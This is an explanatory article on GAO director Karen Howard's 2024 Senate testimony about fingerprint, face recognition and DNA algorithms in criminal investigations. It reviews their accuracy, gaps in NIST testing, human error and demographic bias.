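# Karen Howard's 2024 Senate testimony on algorithms in criminal investigations

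## The hearing, the witness and the reports behind the testimony

On 24 January 2024, Karen Howard, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Criminal Justice and Counterterrorism about software that compares fingerprints, faces and DNA in criminal investigations. She told the senators that the best of these algorithms are fast, consistent and often more accurate than a human analyst working alone, but that poor evidence, human mistakes and gaps in testing can undo those advantages. She said lawmakers could support training, standards, and more openness about how the software performs and when police use it.

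### GAO and its witness

GAO is an independent, nonpartisan agency that audits and evaluates federal programmes for Congress. It has no power to regulate the police forces or software companies it studies. In January 2019 it set up a science team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO later told Congress that it did so after congressional appropriators encouraged it to create a new office for such work.

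The team's products include technology assessments. FEDmanager's *GAO Introduces Technology Assessment Handbook for Agencies* gives the agency's definition, in essence a balanced study of how an innovation affects the world around it, including indirect or delayed effects. An assessment may end in policy options, which GAO's handbook treats as a range of actions a policymaker could consider. These options carry less weight than ordinary GAO advice. GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2021), the source of Howard's three options, states that they are not recommendations to federal agencies. Nextgov's headline, *Law enforcement needs standards for using AI algorithms, GAO official says* (2024), is firmer than that, although Howard did lean towards national standards under questioning.

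According to FedScoop's *GAO names Karen Howard as acting chief scientist*, Howard holds a doctorate in environmental chemistry from the State University of New York and a master's degree in analytical chemistry from Youngstown State University, and she taught science in schools for 12 years before her doctoral work. She joined GAO in 2007. The chair introduced her to the subcommittee as acting chief scientist, a post she had taken when her predecessor left for the private sector. That title was probably out of date, since GAO (2023) had announced a permanent chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, seven weeks earlier. Her written statement and the witness list on the hearing page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions* (2024), both list her as a director. Her authority on the subject came from the work she had overseen. She signed both reports she summarised,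 and she spoke for the agency.

### The hearing

The subcommittee met to examine the AI tools that police already use and discuss what safeguards Congress might write, according to Insider NJ's *Booker to Chair Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on A.I*. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, presided. Tom Cotton of Arkansas was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Booker said that, as far as he knew, no earlier Senate hearing had focused on AI in criminal justice.

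Gilani (2024) published a transcript in *Senators Explore AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions* that shows two senators agreeing more than their parties might suggest. Booker, a former mayor of Newark whose administration brought in new policing technology, pointed out that American police solve only about half of murders. He said that technology could raise that share and build trust, but could also threaten privacy and constitutional protections. His brief spoken opening remarks did not mention race, though he discussed it at length during the later questions. A summary of his position in Insider NJ's *Booker Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* puts more weight on bias and on errors that disproportionately affect people of colour.

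Cotton presented AI to the subcommittee as a tool for investigators. If an investigation begins as a search for a needle in a haystack, he said, AI can supply a magnet. His main example was a child abuse video that British authorities had referred to the Department of Homeland Security. The department ran the faces in it against a large photograph database and found a match, a college sports administrator in Missouri. Investigators also found the child on the man's Facebook page, obtained a warrant and arrested him. Cotton accepted that some worries about the technology were valid, but he was reassured because a human always makes the decision. GAO agrees that a human reviews the output of these systems, but it also counts human review as one source of error, which makes the reassurance weaker than Cotton suggested.

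Two other witnesses appeared with Howard. Armando Aguilar, assistant chief of the Miami Police Department, also sat on the law enforcement subcommittee of a national advisory committee on AI, but in *Prepared Remarks*, Aguilar (2024) said he spoke only for his department. He told the senators that Miami had solved 68% of its murders in 2023, compared with less than 45% for most of his career, and partly credited tools including face recognition, cameras, gunshot detectors and licence plate readers. He also cited a Florida International University study in which violent crimes were 66% more likely to be solved when detectives had used a tool of this kind. Neither figure isolates the effect of the algorithms Howard discussed, because Miami had changed its policing in several ways over the same years and Aguilar's list includes many tools that do not compare a piece of evidence with a person.

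Rebecca Wexler, an assistant professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, was the most critical of the three. In *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* (Wexler, 2024), she asked Congress to open these tools to independent auditors and to stop vendors from withholding evidence as a trade secret. She said she was neutral about the technology and concerned with the legal rules around it.

### What counts as a forensic algorithm

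An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to produce an outcome. A forensic algorithm, as GAO uses the term, looks for similar features in a sample from a crime, such as a smudged print on a window, and a sample from a known source, such as inked prints from an earlier arrest. This helps police judge whether the two samples are associated. GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2020) calls the wider process forensic attribution and stresses that the software does not assign guilt or innocence.

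Federal agencies mainly use three types of algorithms. Latent print algorithms search a database for prints resembling a finger or palm print left on a surface. Face recognition algorithms search for faces resembling a photograph of an unknown person. Probabilistic genotyping software assesses how well a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, fits a particular person of interest. Agencies also use computers to compare irises, voices and handwriting, though less often.

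The definition leaves out much of what the senators discussed. Gunshot detectors, licence plate readers and programs that forecast where crime will happen do not match a trace to a person in this sense. GAO also excluded software for digital forensics and for comparing bullets and cartridge cases, because it found that such tools may not link an individual to an investigation. When Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised ballistics as a promising use of AI, Howard replied that GAO had not studied it. She did say in her opening statement that, in GAO's judgement, the problems it had found probably also apply to algorithms it had not examined.

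The hearing was about AI, but much of what Howard discussed was not AI as she used the word. Her written statement, *Forensic Technology* (Howard, 2024), separates algorithms that use AI, such as face recognition, from those based on mathematical models, such as probabilistic genotyping. The most accurate face recognition systems use convolutional neural networks, a form of machine learning that turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers to compare with the lists from other photographs. The network learns what makes two faces alike from example photographs, not from rules written by its developers. In probabilistic genotyping, people specify a statistical model of how DNA evidence arises, and the software uses it to calculate how probable the evidence would be under competing accounts of who contributed DNA. The statement is less explicit about where latent print software belongs,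 but Howard told Whitehouse that face recognition was the only AI tool GAO had examined in any detail, and she described fingerprint matching to Booker as something computers had done for decades.

The distinction affects which concerns apply. An unrepresentative set of training photographs can skew a face recognition system. For a DNA program, the more pressing questions are whether the model's assumptions hold and whether anyone has tested it on samples as difficult as the one in the case. Some other witnesses drew the line differently from Howard. Wexler's written testimony uses probabilistic genotyping as its leading example of AI that needs outside review, and Aguilar called automated ballistic matching AI. Howard said that people once used the term for much of what they now consider ordinary automation, and that most people who say AI today mean machine learning.

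### How GAO gathered its evidence

The Senate subcommittee had not commissioned the research. The requests came from the House of Representatives: from Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the chair and ranking member of the science committee, and from Mark Takano, with Carolyn Maloney of the oversight committee joining them for the first report. GAO split the work into two phases. The report of May 2020 describes which algorithms federal agencies use and how they work. The report of July 2021 asks how people measure the algorithms' performance, what advantages they have over older methods, what gets in the way of using them well, and what policymakers might do. Nearly everything evaluative in Howard's testimony therefore comes from the second report. (Readers who want to look the reports up should know that the first footnote of her statement swaps their catalogue numbers. GAO-20-479SP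 is the 2020 report and GAO-21-435SP the 2021 one.)

Both reports draw on interviews, documents, published research and case law. GAO obtained information from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, including the FBI, and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that tests face and fingerprint algorithms. For the second report it also interviewed:

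- five state or local police agencies or crime laboratories
- four companies that develop forensic algorithms, which between them covered all three types
- three academic researchers, two industry consultants and three nonprofit groups

The literature search for that report covered the previous five years, and GAO added articles that its interviewees suggested.

Several of Howard's warnings concern local police, so it matters how GAO chose the five non-federal bodies it interviewed. GAO first searched scientific articles, news reports and case law for agencies that were already using the algorithms. It sorted them by whether they bought from the same vendors as federal agencies, then picked five from different regions of the country. This is a sensible way to find informative interviews, but it favours agencies whose use had already attracted attention, and GAO says the five do not represent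 non-federal police in general. A survey of all 50 states was outside the scope of the work. Howard reported that one local agency had chosen a face recognition algorithm partly because it was cheap, but GAO could not tell from the interviews how often this happens.

GAO also convened 16 experts in Washington on 15 and 16 January 2020, with help from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The day-and-a-half meeting had five moderated sessions, covering how agencies use the algorithms, how to characterise their accuracy, their strengths and limitations, the main issues in using them, and possible policies. GAO had the discussion transcribed, asked the experts follow-up questions and sent them drafts of both reports. Seven experts sent technical comments on the first report.

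Six members of the panel worked for federal agencies: three at NIST, two at the FBI and one at the Department of Homeland Security. Two worked for vendors, four were academics and one edited a biometrics journal. The other three came from the Innocence Project, the Federal Defenders of New York and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so critics of the technology were well represented. No member came from a state or local police force, so the five interviews are the main direct source on how those agencies work.

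Wexler was one of the 16, as was Mark Perlin, chief scientist and chief executive of Cybergenetics, which makes a probabilistic genotyping program called TrueAllele. Four years later, Wexler criticised his company in her Senate testimony. She and other Berkeley researchers had tried to buy a licence to study TrueAllele, but Cybergenetics told them in March 2021, after the expert meeting and before the second report, that it did not provide research licences. GAO had checked the panel for conflicts of interest. It accepted experts who reported a conflict if the interest was outside the meeting's subject or if the design of the panel and the study could offset it. Including both a vendor and some of the field's critics was presumably part of that design.

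Wexler's testimony agrees with Howard's that probabilistic genotyping lacks independent review, but the overlap means they did not reach that conclusion independently. Wexler cited GAO for the claim, and she had advised GAO on the subject. (Her footnote cites page 41 of the 2020 report, which has only 18 numbered pages; the 2021 report covers validation.) GAO also relied on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Wexler cited too.

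GAO studied only the use of algorithms in investigations. Its staff read case law but did not study what happens when an algorithm's output reaches a courtroom. Howard reminded Booker of this when he asked whether her call for transparency matched Wexler's. GAO also had not evaluated the tests that the FBI runs on its own algorithms; Howard knew of the tests from FBI officials. Both gaps are directly relevant to Wexler's argument, which was largely about defendants who cannot examine the software used against them.

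The testimony summarized existing work, with a few later additions such as a note on NIST's revived fingerprint testing. After the hearing, a senator asked in writing how Congress could help local police with training, and GAO (2024) again drew on the 2021 report in its reply. By then, the expert meeting had taken place four years earlier and the report was two and a half years old.

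## How the three algorithms work and how accurate they are

The age of GAO's evidence matters most for its accuracy figures, because fingerprint and face software has improved a great deal since GAO collected those figures. Both rank the people in a database, whereas DNA software evaluates the evidence about one person.

### From evidence to candidate list

A fingerprint search starts when someone finds a latent print and photographs or scans it. An analyst decides whether the print is good enough to search. The analyst or the software then marks its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The software compares the types and positions of these points with those of known prints in a database, and gives each known print a similarity score.

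A face search starts with a probe image, the photograph of the unknown person. The neural network converts this image into a list of numbers, called a template, which the software compares with the templates in the database. According to Howard's 2021 report for GAO, the network may not explicitly use features a person would look for, such as the distance between the eyes.

In both cases the algorithm returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring entries, with the best match first. FBI officials told GAO that they typically asked for up to 50 faces, while a state laboratory said it might get five. An analyst then compares the candidates with the evidence and decides whether any is a match.

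Howard used fingerprints to explain the limits of such a list to Booker. In Gilani's transcript, Howard says that the first person on the list is the best match in the database but may still be "a lousy match". The software does not report a percentage, but if it did, she said, the top candidate for a smeared or partial print might score about 35%. The person who left the print may not be in the database at all, though analysts often assume that the right person must be among the top ten. Howard's written statement is less precise. It describes fingerprint candidates as ranked by likelihood, but the software ranks them by similarity, and its scores do not measure the strength of the evidence against anyone.

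Any list of more than one person includes people who did not leave the evidence. If each person appears in the database once, a list of 50 faces contains at least 49 wrong people, and 50 if the right person is not in the database. NIST's *FRVT 1N Report* (2021) distinguishes between "investigation" searches, which have no minimum score, and "identification" searches, which discard candidates below a threshold. Police told GAO that they use face recognition for investigations. A false positive rate means little for investigation searches, because every list contains false positives by design. NIST instead measures how often the software fails to put the right person first, or within the top 50.

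Testers calculate this miss rate only from searches in which the right person is in the database, so it does not show how likely the top candidate in a real case is to be the right person. Suppose a program puts the right person first in 99.5% of such searches, but only half of the people the police are looking for are in the database. The right person will then come first in just under half of all searches, and someone else will come first in the rest.

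### Fingerprint accuracy

GAO's oldest figures came from a 2012 NIST test of latent print software from five vendors. One algorithm provided no data, and another scored 0.0%, apparently because it could not handle that type of input. The other three put the correct print first in 45.1%, 49.3% and 49.8% of searches. Howard's 2021 report summarises these results as a range of 0.0% to 49.8%, which makes the technology look worse than it was.

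The type of input also lowered the scores. GAO took them from results labelled LG, which it considered the closest to what police systems used in 2012. The key in NIST's *ELFT-EFS Evaluation #1 Final Report*, from an earlier round of the same evaluation, describes LG as marked minutiae and ridge counts, without the image of the print. When NIST supplied only the image in 2012, the five algorithms put the right print first in roughly 88 to 100% of searches with excellent prints and 40 to 78% with bad ones. Accuracy fell to between 10 and 40% for prints with only six to ten minutiae.

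In 2018 the FBI tested the algorithm in its own system and found a rank-1 accuracy of 63.3 to 69.6%, meaning that the correct print came first in about two-thirds of searches. GAO warned against comparing this directly with NIST's figures because the two tests used different prints. Accuracy again depended heavily on print quality, with the correct print in the top 20 for 94.4% of "good" prints but only 32.8% of "ugly" ones, the lowest grade above unusable. GAO also reported rank-1 figures of 90.2% and 91.8% from the same study, depending on whether an analyst or the software had marked the features. It did not explain why these are higher than the first range, but they may count only the searches that led to an identification.

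Howard's written statement repeats the range of 63.3 to 69.6%, but its footnote defines accuracy as the share of searches in which the correct person appears anywhere on the candidate list. The 2021 report specifies that the figures count only searches in which the correct person ranked first. The footnote's definition would mean that the FBI's software left the correct person off the list in about a third of searches. Some of those people may have been second or third on the list, where an analyst could still find them.

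The statement also says that independent comparative testing was out of date, though it notes that NIST had relaunched its test in 2020. That test was well under way by the time of the hearing, and NIST had revised its procedure in March 2023. The results are now much better than those GAO had. *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025) lists the latest scores of 12 developers on prints from the Defense Department. Seven developers' algorithms ranked the right person first in more than 90% of searches, led by IDEMIA's at 96.16%. NEC improved from 58.91% with its first submission to 90.42%. But Antheus scored only 14.47%, so performance still varies widely, as Howard warned.

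The current test searches each print against about 1.6 million people and requests 100 candidates. NIST's *innovatrics+0014 ELFT Report Card* (2026) covers software from Innovatrics, which came second on Fiumara's list. With 516 FBI prints from one type of crime, the software failed to rank the right finger first in nine searches (1.7%). With a separate set of 49 FBI casework prints, it failed in five (10.2%), and in two of those searches the right finger was not in the top 100.

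The same report card suggests why the 2012 scores were so low. Among prints with marked features, removing the image and leaving only the marks raised modern software's miss rate from 0.7% to 21% in the larger set and from 10% to 40% in the smaller one. GAO's figures are based on the same kind of marks-only input.

Results also depend heavily on which prints NIST uses. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) reports that a weaker algorithm, from the company Papil11, failed to rank the right person first for 9.1% of the Defense Department prints, 14.2% and 26.5% of the two FBI sets, and 51.5% of a set that NIST added in March 2026. NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026) describes this last set as more than 2,000 previously unreleased prints that certified examiners had judged good enough for identification. Part of the gap may come from how the source of each print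 was established. FBI examiners confirmed the source of each FBI print, which favours prints that a human could match. The new prints came from a fingerprint collection exercise, whose organisers presumably knew who had left each print.

A test database of 1.6 million people is also small compared with the FBI's, which held more than 78 million criminal fingerprint records in March 2021. A larger database contains more people whose prints might happen to resemble the evidence.

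Software that ranks candidates well can still be poor at telling a strong match from a weak one. On Fiumara's list, Beijing Hisign's program put the right person first in 95.08% of searches. NIST then set a minimum score that would let through a false match in 1% of searches for people who were not in the database. With that threshold, the program missed 52.71% of the people who were in it, compared with 6.24% for IDEMIA's. The weaker program could badly mislead an analyst who trusts the order of its candidate list or the score beside the first name.

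### Face recognition accuracy

The 2021 report gives false negative rates for facial recognition algorithms from two vendors that supplied federal law enforcement. A false negative here is a search that did not put the right person first. With mugshots as probe images and a database of 1.6 million people, the rates were 0.1 to 0.66%. With webcam images, they were 0.88 to 3.17%. Expanding the database to 12 million people raised the mugshot rates to between 0.13 and 1.17%, a smaller increase than the poorer-quality webcam images caused.

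A longer list misses fewer people, but it gives the analyst more wrong people to rule out. The algorithm that the FBI had chosen missed 0.88% of people when the right person had to be ranked first, and 0.28% when that person could be anywhere in the top 50.

Police often have worse photographs than the ones used to get these results. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. About 86% of the images in the test were frontal mugshots. Fewer than 1% were "wild" images, such as news photographs in which the face may be turned away or partly hidden. With those, one police supplier's algorithm missed the match 5.1% of the time. Most algorithms could not match a side view to a frontal mugshot. The figures are also averages over everyone in the test, and error rates differed by sex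 and race.

The leading products have continued to improve. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC a false negative rate of 0.15% in identification mode. This figure is not directly comparable with GAO's because identification mode also requires the right person to score above a threshold. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests, including a search of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

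Howard's example understated the technology's speed. Her written statement cites a vendor whose algorithm took five seconds to search a test database of 363 people. ROC (2025), another vendor, reported that its software had searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in NIST's evaluation.

### Gaps in NIST's testing

NIST tests only algorithms that developers choose to submit, and companies that sold to the police did not have to take part. By GAO's count, NIST had evaluated 286 face recognition algorithms from 76 developers between 2018 and the 2021 report. GAO interviewed two local agencies that had experience with face recognition. One was using an algorithm from a vendor that submitted software to NIST, and the other had previously used one from a vendor that did not.

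Developers submit their software as a "black box", which NIST can run without knowing exactly what is inside. GAO could therefore confirm that federal agencies used products from vendors that NIST had tested, but not that they used the same versions. Accuracy can vary greatly between versions. Four algorithms from a single vendor had miss rates from 0.10% to 2.09% with mugshots. FBI officials told GAO that an agency can ask its vendor whether NIST has tested the version it is buying, but the agency then has to rely on the vendor's answer.

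In her written statement, Howard makes the same complaint about fingerprint software and says that police cannot use the results to judge a specific algorithm. That is no longer true of every entry. NIST's *Neurotechnology+0127* (2026) names the product, MegaMatcher, and gives identification numbers for the parts that extract features and run the search. The developer supplies these details. Papil11's report card, by contrast, names no product.

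Even when the version is known, NIST tests only the software, so its tests do not measure whether an analyst chose a suitable image or picked the right person from the list. Some police agencies told GAO that they ran their own tests under working conditions, but outsiders could not easily get the results.

### DNA and the likelihood ratio

Certain stretches of DNA vary in length from person to person. A laboratory copies them and produces a graph of peaks. The position of a peak shows the length of a fragment, and its height shows how much of that DNA is present. A clean sample from one person is fairly easy to read. In a mixture, peaks from different people can overlap, some may be missing because the DNA has degraded, and the laboratory process can add false ones. An analyst removes the false peaks they recognise and may decide how many people contributed. The software then considers many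 combinations of possible contributors and calculates how well each would explain the graph.

Its main output is the likelihood ratio:

**LR = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)**

Here E is the DNA evidence, H₁ is the hypothesis that the person of interest contributed to the sample, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did so instead. P(E | H₁) is the probability of that evidence if H₁ is true. A ratio of 10,000 means the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the person of interest contributed than if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports H₁, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

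This is different from the probability that the person contributed, which also depends on the other evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

**odds after the DNA test = odds before the test × LR**

Suppose the odds that a man contributed to the sample were 1 to 100,000 before the test, roughly what they would be if anyone in a medium-sized city could have left it. A ratio of 10,000 raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same DNA result would raise the probability to 99.99%. An investigator who reads the ratio as a probability will treat these two cases the same.

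Howard's written statement wrongly presents the likelihood ratio as a measure of how probable it is that the sample contains the person's DNA. Howard's 2021 report says explicitly that the two are not the same. The statement then warns that some police misread the ratio as the chance that a suspect is guilty. That error is more serious, because someone can leave DNA at a scene without committing a crime, but the statement's own definition makes it more likely.

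The ratio also depends on the sample. GAO found that typical ratios ranged from close to zero to more than two quintillion (2 followed by 18 zeros). In tests that the FBI helped to run, degrading a sample cut a true contributor's ratio by a factor of about 10 million, and adding a third person's DNA to a two-person mixture cut it by a factor of 1,000. A low ratio may therefore reflect a poor sample. Laboratories also disagreed about how to treat middling ratios. One expert told GAO that some laboratories treated anything between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, although a national working group on DNA methods advised against this and the Justice Department told its analysts not to.

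To validate the software, laboratories prepare samples from known people and check that contributors get high ratios and non-contributors get low ones. The largest study GAO described used data from 31 laboratories on STRmix, the program the FBI uses. Out of 28.25 million tests of non-contributors, 20 produced ratios above 10,000, or about one in 1.4 million. The highest ratio was 505,924. The FBI told GAO that the vast majority of the ratios were below 1.

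If the program's probabilities are correct, the average ratio for unrelated non-contributors cannot exceed 1. (Multiplying each possible ratio by P(E | H₂) and adding the results gives a sum of P(E | H₁) terms, which is at most 1.) No more than one non-contributor in 10,000 should therefore reach a ratio of 10,000, or about 2,825 in a study of this size. The 20 observed are far below that limit, and GAO also judged the results consistent with theory. But the total combines many samples, so the error rate could be higher among the most difficult mixtures.

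The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was mainly concerned about difficult mixtures. In 2016 it concluded that published studies had established the method's validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. It thought further research could probably extend this range. The 31-laboratory study, partly a response to the council, added a great deal of data. It did less to meet the council's demand for independent evaluation, because the FBI and other law enforcement agencies carried it out.

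GAO found in 2021 that most validation studies came from software developers or law enforcement. Laboratories struggled to publish their own because journal editors did not consider them novel. In a draft review that June, NIST said there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was, including interpretation by software. NIST had given different laboratories the same mixtures to interpret, but it had not compared the programs under a range of conditions. Wexler told the subcommittee about a homicide case in which two programs disagreed on whether the defendant's DNA was in the sample.

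When Booker asked Howard about the lack of independent validation, she agreed and explained that vendors did not have to submit their algorithms to NIST. That explanation fits face and fingerprint software. GAO had found a more basic problem with DNA programs in 2021: NIST had no comparative test for them.

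## Human error and demographic bias

NIST's tests leave out the decisions people make before and after the software runs. According to Gilani's transcript, Howard told Senator Whitehouse that every AI tool is "the middle piece of an evidence process". She also told Senator Alex Padilla that many of the most publicised errors with forensic algorithms had been traced to human analysts.

### Before the search

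Analysts rely largely on professional judgement to decide whether a print is good enough to search. According to Howard's 2021 report, they may search a worse print than they would normally accept when a case is urgent or has few leads, as in a terrorism investigation. Standards for photographs also vary. An FBI official told GAO that local police may use probe images the FBI would reject, and the software can return a candidate list however poor the image is.

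A legal expert told GAO that analysts sometimes edit a probe image to improve the chance of a result. They may adjust the contrast, turn the face towards the front or add open eyes over closed ones. Turning the face can help, because the algorithms work best with frontal photographs. But an analyst who adds eyes is guessing what they look like, and the software compares them as if they belonged to the person in the picture. GAO gave no figures for how often analysts edit images.

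Padilla raised a more extreme case from 2020, in which a California police department generated a 3D image of a suspect's face from crime scene DNA, then tried to search for that face with recognition software. Howard replied that she had seen no data showing that anyone had tested the reconstruction, or showing whether even the best algorithms could reliably search for a face made this way.

The accuracy of fingerprint algorithms depends heavily on how well a person marks the print's features. In NIST's 2012 test, accuracy improved by 12 to 15% when analysts could see the matching print while they marked the latent one. Analysts can't do this in a real case, but the improvement shows roughly how much imprecise marking reduces accuracy. GAO found that vendors typically do not teach analysts how to mark prints to get the most from their systems.

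### Comparing faces

Howard told the senators that a very accurate algorithm and a well-trained analyst may do best together. Her evidence was an experiment by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), reported in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They showed participants 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people, and asked them to rate each pair on a seven-point scale. Students did the test in one session, and everyone else had three months.

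The score is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Group | Participants | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners, whose detailed comparisons can support court cases | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, whose quicker comparisons can help generate leads | 30 | 0.87 |
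| Superrecognisers, who are exceptionally good with faces but untrained | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best of four algorithms | – | 0.96 |

When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median rose to 1.0, a better result than they got by averaging two examiners' ratings.

GAO's 2021 report wrongly presents the experiment's scores as true positive rates, which measure the share of genuine matches that someone detects. Howard's written statement also errs in saying that the algorithm beat 73% of trained human analysts, because that figure includes the untrained superrecognisers. Among the forensic examiners alone, 35% did better than the algorithm.

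The statement's summary also describes combining algorithms with analysts as common practice in federal law enforcement. But Phillips and colleagues averaged judgements that examiners and the algorithm had made separately, and no examiner saw the algorithm's score. A police analyst starts from a list that the software has already selected, so the experiment does not show that the usual procedure is equally accurate. The experiment also used roughly frontal photographs from a good camera, and the researchers called for further tests with low-quality images and more diverse faces.

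*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a test closer to police work, modelled on the task of passport officers who check a list of faces returned by software. Forensic examiners got 69% right, superrecognisers 76% and students 46%. Training evidently helps, but even the examiners were wrong about three times in ten.

### The influence of an earlier answer

A reviewer who knows what the software concluded may find it hard to judge the faces independently. Karen Howard cited an experiment on this, reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020). (The first author, John J. Howard, is not the witness.) The researchers recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some saw no earlier decision, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different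 people" and were told that the labels came from either a human or a computer. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs that showed different people when the pairs were labelled "same person", 17% when they were labelled "different people", and 19% when they had no label. The "same person" label also helped volunteers recognise more of the true matches (72% compared with 66%), so overall accuracy hardly changed. Labels from humans and computers had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone.

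The researchers used signal detection theory to separate two possible explanations. The labels could have distracted people from the faces, or they could have changed how much resemblance people required before declaring a match. The theory measures these separately:

**sensitivity: d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)**

**criterion: c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]**

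Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference small enough to be chance. The criterion moved from 0.05 to 0.27, a clear difference. People could tell faces apart about as well as before, but they accepted a weaker resemblance when someone or something had already called the faces a match.

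Karen Howard's statement presents this as a finding about analysts, but the volunteers were members of the public. Trained examiners might resist the effect better, and Howard and colleagues suggested that examiners could learn to use an algorithm's decisions well. A ranked list is also a less explicit signal than the label "same person".

Other experiments have found a similar effect. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early one with a fictitious algorithm that was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and undecided in the rest. Participants followed its labels even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks made the faces harder to compare. This is worrying for police work, where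 faces are often partly hidden. But in one experiment that *Time Pressure* reviews, labels based on a real face recognition system made people more accurate than they were without help.

### Fingerprint examiners and the Mayfield case

For fingerprints, Howard's main evidence of bias was a much smaller study. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five experts prints they had previously matched, this time with misleading information about the prints' context. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that one expert still called the prints a match, three said they did not match and one could not decide.

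The result shows that context can change an expert's conclusion, but five experts are too few to estimate how often this happens. The context also pushed them away from a match. If their original decisions were right, it led them to miss correct identifications, not to make false ones, which are the main danger to an innocent person.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) measured false identifications on a larger scale, giving 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, examiners declared six false matches, a rate of about 0.1%. They also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error.

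Howard cited this study as evidence that false positives are rare. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers chose the non-matching pairs from difficult results of searches in an FBI database of more than 58 million people. But the examiners knew they were in a study, and most had volunteered. The rate is also only for a single comparison. If an examiner compared a print with 20 wrong candidates and had the same chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false match would be about 3%.

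No two examiners made the same false match, so Ulery and colleagues concluded that a second examiner who did not know the first one's decision would probably have caught all six. In the Brandon Mayfield case, several FBI analysts made errors.

Mayfield was a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched a database for a match to a fingerprint from the investigation and wrongly identified it as his. ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (2006) reported that the authorities arrested him on 6 May and secretly held him as a material witness. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Daoud. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI examined Daoud's prints, withdrew its identification and formally apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

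The inspector general blamed the examiners' errors and said more rigorous work could have prevented the misidentification. Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. ABC News reported that one examiner admitted the laboratory might have been more sceptical, and might have caught the mistake, if the candidate had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

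This case supports Howard's claim about human error, but the software contributed too. A database search returns the closest matches, so a wrong candidate is likely to look more convincing than a suspect found another way. Ulery and colleagues warned that this could make examiners more likely to err. Law enforcement officials told GAO that cases like Mayfield's had led to better training and to "blinded" checks, in which the second analyst does not know the first one's conclusion.

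### Differences between groups

GAO's figures on demographic bias come from a 2019 study by NIST, its first on the subject. NIST found that false positive rates varied by as much as 100-fold across demographic groups and were typically two to five times higher for women than for men. One company that supplied a federal agency had a false positive rate of 0.00851% for white women and 0.00275% for white men. False negative rates varied less.

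GAO called both of the supplier's rates quite low but did not specify whether they apply to each comparison of two photographs. If they do, comparing one photograph with a million others would still produce about 85 false matches at the higher rate and 28 at the lower one.

These rates do not apply directly to police searches, which usually have no minimum score. For a group whose members the software confuses more easily, the wrong people on the list tend to have higher scores and may look like stronger candidates. The software is also more likely to confuse people of the same sex, age and race, so reviewers may have to choose among similar-looking people. Howard and colleagues note that people are generally worse at telling apart faces from races they have less experience with. Human review may therefore be least reliable in the same cases where the software is least reliable.

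Karen Howard said that there was no agreement on the exact causes of demographic differences. GAO identified three factors that matter for police use.

People of colour are over-represented in mugshot databases, so the software falsely matches them more often even if it is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a city has two groups of 100,000 people each. The police database contains 10,000 people from group A and 30,000 from group B. Each comparison with an innocent person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false match, whatever group they belong to. In 1,000 searches, the software will produce about 100 false matches to people in group A and 300 to people in group B.

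Everyone in the database runs the same risk of a false match, but group B has three times as many people in it. If the software's false positive rate were also three times as high for group B, that group would have about 900 false matches, nine times as many as group A. Better software can remove the difference in error rates but not the difference in how many people from each group are in the database. Driving licence photographs would represent the population more evenly, but using them would expose many more people to police searches without their consent.

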